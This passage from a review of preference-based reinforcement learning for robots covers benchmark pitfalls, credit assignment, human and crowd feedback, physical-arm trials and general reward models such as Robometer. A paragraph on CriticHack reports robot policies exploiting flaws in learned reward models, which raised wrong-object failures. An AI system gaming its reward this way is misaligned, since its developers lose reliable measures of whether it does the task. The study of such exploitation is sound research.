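Gao and colleagues avoided D4RL for this reason and used Meta-World instead. But Meta-World is only a simulator, and the problem can recur if the dataset is unsuitable. Besides the zero-reward policies, Yang and colleagues trained policies with random rewards and with the true rewards negated. The table gives normalised returns for five more of their tasks.

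| Task | Zero | Random | Reversed | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object past a wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 102.2 |
| Kick a ball into a goal | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 45.4 |
| Hammer a nail | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 50.3 |
| Take a ring off a peg | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 26.6 |
| Push a coffee mug | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 59.4 |

Only the coffee task clearly needs a good reward. On the ball task, the policy did about as well when the program rewarded exactly the wrong behaviour as when the policy learned from answers. On the task of pushing past a wall, the policy scored 74.8 with Preference Transformer's learned reward and 7.4 with the disagreement-based method's reward. Both methods would have scored higher with no reward.

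Yang and colleagues attribute OPRIDE's lead over the false rewards to their harder data. Only 5 percent of it came from slightly disturbed versions of a hand-programmed expert, whereas all of the data did in an earlier study where false rewards worked well. The problem of false rewards working well mainly concerns offline learning. An online method starts with no stored behaviour to copy, so a useless reward is more likely to produce a useless policy.

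### Why scores from different papers don't compare

Tests of the same method on the same task often give very different results. On Meta-World's lever-pulling task, a simple reward model with implicit Q-learning succeeded in 95 percent of attempts with 200 answers in Gao and colleagues' tests. A similar method succeeded in 38 percent with 500 answers in the *PAWS* tests. Preference Transformer's success rates in these two sets of tests were 73 and 47 percent. Yang and colleagues report 49 for Preference Transformer with ten answers, but that figure is a normalised return, so it isn't directly comparable with the success rates.

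One reason is that the best policy in the *PAWS* data pulled the lever successfully in only 80 percent of attempts, so a method that mostly copies the data had little chance of reaching 95 percent. Following the CPL experiments, *PAWS* also changed the task by starting the gripper in random positions and removing the previous step from the observations, which makes it harder for a policy to tell how fast things are moving.

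A method's average score also depends on how hard the chosen tasks are. Gao and colleagues tested eight Meta-World tasks and *PAWS* tested ten, but only three tasks were in both sets.

The number of answers is also an inconsistent measure of how much information a method received. B-Pref's 20,000 answers on the sweeping task covered clips totalling a million steps, counting repeats. The 500 answers in *PAWS* covered 64,000 steps, and OPRIDE's ten covered 1,000. An offline method is also given stored behaviour that an online method would have to collect.

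#### Strong copying, few runs and peak scores

Behaviour cloning can account for much of a good score. In the *PAWS* data with 500 answers, the policies that produced the clips succeeded in 51 percent of attempts on average, and behaviour cloning succeeded in 57 percent. A method that reached 60 percent would have learned very little from the answers. At sweeping an object into a hole, behaviour cloning succeeded in 58 percent of attempts in *PAWS* but only 7 percent in Gao and colleagues' tests, where it meant copying a single demonstration. Beating behaviour cloning is therefore much harder in *PAWS*.

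Chance also affects the results more than is apparent from the averages. With 100 answers on the sweep task, Gao and colleagues report 50 percent for SPW and 40 percent for the standard reward model. The standard deviations over five runs were 16 and 29 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 15 points, larger than the difference itself. B-Pref's interquartile mean is less sensitive to unusual runs, but if two of ten runs fail completely, it ignores both.

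Some papers report results for the final policy and others for the best one. *PAWS* tested each policy in 25 attempts at regular intervals, averaged eight neighbouring results and reported the peak. Each average therefore covers 200 attempts and has a standard error of about 3.5 points if the true success rate is 50 percent. The highest of 20 separate averages from a single run would then be about 57 percent, even if the policy never improved. Methods tested more often have more chances of a lucky peak. *PAWS* tested its own method every 250 training steps and the others every 5,000, so the number of chances probably differed.

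The definition of success can vary too. A researcher may count an attempt as successful if the robot solves the task at any moment, or only if the task is still solved at the end. An arm that puts the lid on a box and then knocks it off succeeds only under the first definition.

Average returns would be a useful check, but the ones in *PAWS* seem to contain copying errors. With 500 answers, behaviour cloning and P-IQL have identical returns on eight of the ten tasks, including peg insertion, where their success rates were 48 and 78 percent.

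#### A benchmark that changed without notice

Meta-World's developers replaced its original rewards (V1) with new ones (V2) after users reported problems. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) attributes the difference between its baseline results and those in the original Meta-World paper to this change. For picking up and placing an object, V1 rewards start slightly below zero and reach about 1,200, while V2 rewards run from 0 to 10.

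McLean and colleagues show how much this can distort a comparison. They reran Soft Modularization and MOORE, two methods that each learn ten tasks at once. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Method | Published score | Rerun with V1 rewards | Rerun with V2 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

MOORE's published score is 17 points higher than Soft Modularization's. When both methods use the same rewards, Soft Modularization is slightly ahead on V2 and ten points ahead on V1. The published gap apparently reflects the change in the benchmark more than the difference between the methods.

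These methods learned directly from the benchmark's reward, so the experiment doesn't show how the change affects learning from comparisons. It could affect which clips the scripted teacher prefers, because the teacher adds up the benchmark's reward. A fixed threshold for "equal", such as the 12.5 in the LiRE experiments, also has a very different effect when a single step can earn 1,200.

The 2025 release of Meta-World lets researchers choose either version by name and adds sets of 25 tasks, which take about half as much computing as the full 50. McLean and colleagues advise researchers to state which version they used and run competing methods themselves instead of copying published scores.

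### Measuring credit directly

A simulator provides the true reward at every step, so researchers could easily check how a reward model divides credit among the steps. Most report only returns or success rates, though some also plot the learned and true rewards for a few clips. The few numerical results include Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz's correlations with the true step rewards and the rank correlations in *PAWS*. Hwang and colleagues reported accuracy at ranking whole clips, but a model can rank clips correctly while crediting the wrong steps.

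Even a correlation between learned and true rewards can be misleading if it combines steps from many clips. Suppose the true rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in one clip and 7, 8 and 9 in another, and the model predicts 2 for every step of the first and 8 for every step of the second. The correlation over all six steps is 0.96, although the model does not distinguish between steps within either clip. To test credit assignment, researchers need to calculate the correlation within each clip and average the results.

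Simulated benchmarks also need a definition of correct credit. In the earlier delivery example, driving away from the destination to pick up a coin has a reward of 0 and an advantage of −1, while driving towards the destination has a reward of −1 and an advantage of 0. A model that learned the advantages perfectly would rank these two moves in the opposite order from the true rewards, so a fair test compares each model with the quantity it is meant to learn.

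The rank correlations in *PAWS* meet both conditions, because the team calculated them within clips and used the expert's action probabilities, which reflect advantages. The per-task results also provide a rough test of whether better credit leads to better policies. Across the ten tasks, PAWS's rank correlations and success rates had a correlation of about 0.7, but easy tasks might raise both.

Comparing two methods on the same task removes most of that problem. Replacing single-step weights with whole-clip weights raised the rank correlation for drawer opening by 0.37, but raised success by only 8 percentage points. For sliding a plate, it raised the rank correlation by only 0.01 and success by 22 points. Over all ten tasks, the correlation between the two improvements is about −0.1. Ten tasks are too few to rule out a link, but in these tests a higher success rate was not a reliable sign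 of better credit for single steps.

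## Do the results hold with real people and real robots?

The results hold only partly. In simulation, policies trained on human answers do about as well as policies trained on scripted ones, but the human studies are small or use datasets that a policy can largely copy. Very few experiments have had people compare a physical robot's attempts. Most trials on real arms use policies from simulation, corrections from a human operator, or general reward models trained on comparisons that no person made.

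### Small studies with human answers

Lee and colleagues gave the human answers in the PEBBLE experiments themselves. They used 50 answers to teach a simulated cart to swing a pole, another 50 to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip, and 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a front leg. The two-legged walker had earned the maximum benchmark score on one leg, and they used another 200 answers to teach it to walk on both. No task took more than an hour of human time. The team could also teach the same robot to wave a different leg or spin the other way, so the answers clearly controlled what it learned.

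These results appear as videos and still frames, without success rates. The trainers had also designed the method and knew what kind of answers it needed. People without that knowledge might need to give more answers.

*PAWS* collected comparisons from ten people outside the research team. Each judged 50 pairs of clips of a simulated arm pressing a button and 50 pairs of it opening a door, and had to pick a winner every time. The researchers trained one policy per method on each person's answers. The table gives average success rates in percent, with margins of two standard errors.

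| Method | Press a button | Open a door |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 44.7 ± 2.4 | 73.6 ± 2.4 |
| CPL | 47.5 ± 7.4 | 55.6 ± 9.2 |
| IPL | 47.8 ± 4.2 | 76.2 ± 3.3 |
| P-IQL | 53.2 ± 3.7 | 64.0 ± 3.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 55.2 ± 5.6 | 76.9 ± 4.4 |
| PAWS, transformer | 57.2 ± 5.6 | 82.2 ± 3.8 |
| PAWS, simple network | 56.2 ± 5.6 | 86.0 ± 3.0 |

On door opening, the simple-network version of PAWS significantly outperformed every rival except Preference Transformer under a strict correction for multiple tests, and every rival under a more lenient one. On button pressing, it significantly outperformed only behaviour cloning, and only under the lenient correction.

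We can't tell from these scores whether people gave better or worse answers than the scripted teacher. Behaviour cloning ignores the answers, but its scores here differ from the 69 and 48 percent it got in the main tests with 50 scripted answers, so the recorded clips or the test conditions must have differed. The lead over behaviour cloning is a fairer measure. For the simple-network version of PAWS, that lead was 13 and 17 points with scripted answers and about 12 points on both tasks with human ones. With human answers, CPL and P-IQL did worse than behaviour cloning at opening the door.

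### Crowd workers and scripted teachers

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected answers on a larger scale for *Uni-RLHF*. They paid about 100 people, none with experience of robotics or reinforcement learning, to judge clips from 30 tasks. The workers received written instructions and five worked examples. The researchers also mixed in some questions that experts had answered, and discarded work that fell below an accuracy threshold.

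The table compares policies trained with IQL on crowd answers, scripted answers and the true reward. The scores are averages over nine locomotion datasets, six maze datasets and nine datasets of a simulated robot hand, with three runs each. The transformer resembles Preference Transformer.

| Tasks | True reward | Scripted, simple network | Crowd, simple network | Scripted, transformer | Crowd, transformer |
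|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Maze | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| Robot hand | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 54.1 |

Crowd answers were nearly as useful as scripted ones, but many of these datasets are a weak test. On four of the nine robot-hand datasets, every reward, including the true one, led to a score below 7. On the three recorded from experts, nearly every reward led to a score above 100. The two pen-rotation datasets without expert recordings are more informative. On those, the simple network scored 57 and 63 with crowd answers and 50 and 60 with scripted answers, while IQL scored 78 and 83 with the true reward.

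People and scripted teachers can give different answers even when the resulting scores are similar. Kim and colleagues compared their answers and found high disagreement on every task they checked. In one maze example, the person noticed which way the robot was heading, but the scripted teacher only added up rewards and chose the other clip. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* reports that one combination of Preference Transformer and an offline algorithm did much worse with scripted answers than with human ones. A method's ranking in scripted tests may therefore change when people answer.

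### Trials on physical arms

The *SENIOR* team rebuilt four tasks in simulation to match a real set-up, trained policies there, and ran them on a physical arm without further training. A depth camera and printed markers gave the arm each object's position. For each method, the team chose the best policy from several runs and tried it 20 times per task. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | Average in simulation | Average on the arm | Open door | Close door | Open box | Close box |
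|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 80 | 34 | 50 | 45 | 30 | 10 |
| MRN | 84 | 50 | 55 | 80 | 35 | 30 |
| QPA | 93 | 49 | 30 | 95 | 35 | 35 |
| M-RUNE | 89 | 58 | 40 | 100 | 55 | 35 |
| SENIOR with MRN | 98 | 84 | 85 | 100 | 90 | 60 |

SENIOR's performance dropped much less than the other methods' between simulation and the real arm. QPA opened the door every time in simulation but only 30 percent of the time in reality, so a high simulated score does not reliably predict a physical result. *SENIOR* reports no human answers for these tasks, so the trials test how well policies transfer from simulation, not whether people can teach a real arm. Each method was also tested with only one policy, so the trials can't show whether a policy from another training run would have transferred equally well.

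Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, trained a physical arm with a person watching. When the arm was about to do something wrong, the person took over with a handheld controller. The program stored the person's action as preferred and the action the robot had proposed in the same state as rejected. It then trained the policy with this additional loss:

preference loss = β(s) · (distance to the person's action − distance to the rejected action)

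Both distances start from the policy's current action, so lowering the loss moves the policy towards the correction and away from the mistake. The factor β(s), between 0 and 1, controls how much the correction counts in each state. In states where the person intervened, its target is:

target for β(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q(s, person's action) − Q(s, policy's action))))

If the critic gives the person's action a value 2 higher than the policy's, the target is 0.88. If the policy has improved and the critic now gives its action a value 2 higher than the person's, the target falls to 0.12. In states without interventions, training pushes β(s) towards zero.

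This comparison concerns two actions at one moment, so there is no need to divide credit within a clip. The person has also been watching the robot all along, so they have the context that the single-step clips of 2017 lacked. But a person may step in late. If the arm has been approaching a bell from the side for some time, a correction near the bell doesn't show which earlier movement put the arm on the wrong path.

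The arm also learned from a few successful demonstrations and from a reward for completing the task, which an image classifier supplied. After training, it pressed a bell in 100 percent of attempts, pushed a ball to its goal in 70 percent and moved a sandbag in 68 percent. SILRI, a rival method that imitates the corrections, reached 100, 46 and 66 percent, so the only clear gain was in pushing the ball. Without the usual reinforcement learning update for the policy, success at pressing the bell fell to 34 percent, so the corrections were not enough by themselves.

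Mo and colleagues also tested the sandbag task with less precise corrections, in which the operator only moved the arm to a safe area instead of back towards the goal. Success fell to 52 percent with their method and to 30 percent with SILRI. This suggests that treating a correction as a preference is safer than copying it when the person knows what is wrong but doesn't show how to fix it.

The table-setting, toast-serving and folding experiments by Torne and colleagues are closer to the original idea, because people compared recorded attempts by a real robot arm.

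### Robometer: one reward model for many tasks

The methods above need new answers or corrections to learn each task. A general reward model could avoid this by scoring a task it has never seen from a video and a written instruction. *RoboReward* (2026) describes two such models, trained on 45,000 robot recordings with progress scores. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) added comparisons between whole trajectories and used a much larger dataset.

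Robometer's dataset has over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people and many failed attempts. The model builds on a vision-language model with four billion parameters and learns to predict three things at once: which of two videos better follows the instruction, how far the task has progressed at each frame, and whether the task is complete. The training loss is the sum of the three prediction losses.

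No person judges the pairs. The training program creates the comparisons in three ways:

- It pairs a successful attempt with a failed one at the same task, or two attempts with different progress scores, and labels the better one as preferred.
- It pairs videos of two different tasks and gives the instruction for one of them. The other video loses, and its progress target is zero throughout.
- It plays part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work. The original wins, and the progress targets fall during the reversed part.

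For a successful video of T frames, the progress target is simply the share of the video that has passed:

target progress at frame t = t / T

The researchers tested the effect of the comparisons on recordings from scenes that were not in the training data. "Order in time" is the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos. "Ranking" measures how well the final scores order failed, partly successful and successful attempts. A value of 1 means a perfect order, and 0 means no relation.

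| Training | Order in time | Ranking | Score gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The comparisons hardly changed the score for order in time but greatly improved the score for ranking. RoboReward's smaller model scored 0.88 for order in time and 0.50 for ranking.

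Robometer also worked as a reward on a physical arm. The arm started with a pre-trained policy that succeeded 20 percent of the time, and a person only had to reset the scene between attempts. After 10,000 steps, about 45 minutes, success rose to 85 percent with Robometer and 55 percent with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20 to 70 percent with Robometer and stayed at 20 percent with RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the differences are large.

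### Do general reward models credit the right steps?

Robometer gives every frame a score, but its training data contain little evidence about which frame mattered. Suppose a successful eight-frame video shows the arm approaching a drawer for six frames, grasping the handle in the seventh and pulling in the eighth. The progress target rises by 0.125 at every frame, so the grasp gets the same credit as each frame of the approach. Robometer therefore assumes that credit is divided evenly across frames, whereas the standard method doesn't specify how to divide it.

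The comparisons don't settle this either. Robometer predicts the preferred video with a separate output rather than by adding up frame scores, so the preference loss can affect the frame scores only through the layers that both outputs share. Failed attempts have no progress targets, so nothing in the data marks where they went wrong. The model can still learn something about mistakes from the reversed videos. In one plotted example, its score dropped sharply when a robot let go of a marker, while RoboReward's stayed high.

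A high correlation between a model's scores and time is weak evidence that the model assigns credit well, because a model that measured only elapsed time would have a perfect correlation. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) gives the example of a robot that sweeps a rag across a table and stops with the stain still there. A score that follows motion or elapsed time would rise during this failed attempt.

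Policies can exploit such errors. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that training on a drawer task with Robometer or RoboReward increased both successes and failures involving the wrong object, while training with the true reward increased only successes. With Robometer's own training recipe, the rate of wrong-object failures was about five points higher than with a reward for actual progress on the task. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) independently tested Robometer on four sets of tasks, with about 10,000 simulated attempts per set, and found that it judged success poorly on one of them.

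*FLORA* (2026) tests credit for single steps more directly by measuring what share of a robot's failing steps each model detected. FLORA's own reward model detected 53.3 percent, and no other model in the comparison detected more than 11.7 percent. But FLORA's model also marked about 11 percent of normal steps as failures. If 50 of 1,000 steps were failures, it would correctly flag about 27 and wrongly flag about 105. These flags are useful for finding clips to review, but using them as a reward would punish many good movements.

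### Vision-language models in place of people

A vision-language model can also answer the preference queries for a single task, as in Wu and colleagues' drawer experiment. These models usually compare two images, which avoids ambiguity about which moment in a clip determined the preference but leaves out the context that a clip provides.

Error rates vary widely. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several models on 100 pairs of images per task. Gemini-2.0-Flash was the most reliable, answering more than 70 percent correctly on every task. An error rate near 30 percent would still be a serious problem for a method that treats every answer as correct, as it was for PEBBLE in the RIME experiments. Gemini-2.0-Flash is now old, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

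Some of the errors are also systematic. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) found that small models chose the second image in at least 80 percent of their answers on Meta-World, regardless of what it showed. If the second image is better in half of the pairs, a model with this bias can be right at most 70 percent of the time. Showing each pair in both orders would reveal the bias but double the number of queries.

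The same study limits the damage by using the answers to learn a potential Φ, a score for each state, and adding only its change to the task's ordinary reward:

added reward = γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

A step gains credit if it leads to a better state and loses credit if it leads to a worse one. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate terms cancel, so a robot can't gain by moving back and forth between two states, and the best policy stays the same. Even when the answers were close to random guessing, the robot did no worse than with the ordinary reward alone.

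Ratings may give smoother credit than comparisons. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) plots learned rewards along expert attempts at three Meta-World tasks. Rewards learned from a vision-language model's ratings followed true progress more closely than rewards learned from its comparisons, and were less noisy from step to step.

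### Long tasks, disagreement and fatigue

Most of these tasks are short. Mo and colleagues found that learning became harder as tasks got longer, and Torne and colleagues point out that clips from different stages of a long task are hard to compare. Robometer uses only eight frames at a time, always including the first and the current one. In a ten-minute cooking task, the frames would be nearly a minute and a half apart, so they might not show whether the robot had already added the salt.

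The studies also provide little evidence about how much people disagree. *PAWS* trained each policy on one person's answers, so its margins of error combine differences between people with chance differences between training runs. Yuan and colleagues reached 98 percent agreement with experts on a simulated driving task, but only after filtering out inaccurate work. *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023) shows five people's preferences separately. The five mostly agreed, but they saw different random clips, which may explain some of the differences.

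Disagreement matters because the standard loss treats it as indifference. If one person prefers a fast clip and another prefers a careful one, their answers have the same effect as two answers of "equal", so the reward model learns that the clips are equally good even though neither person thinks so.

Fatigue has had even less attention, although *FARPLS* (2024), which presents a system for labelling robot trajectories, describes the mental effort of comparing them as a major burden. At the pace people managed in 2017, each *PAWS* participant's 100 answers would take five to eight minutes, while PEBBLE's larger budgets would take many hours. Sessions as short as those with *PAWS* participants can't show whether someone would still notice a brief slip of the gripper after several hours of watching clips.
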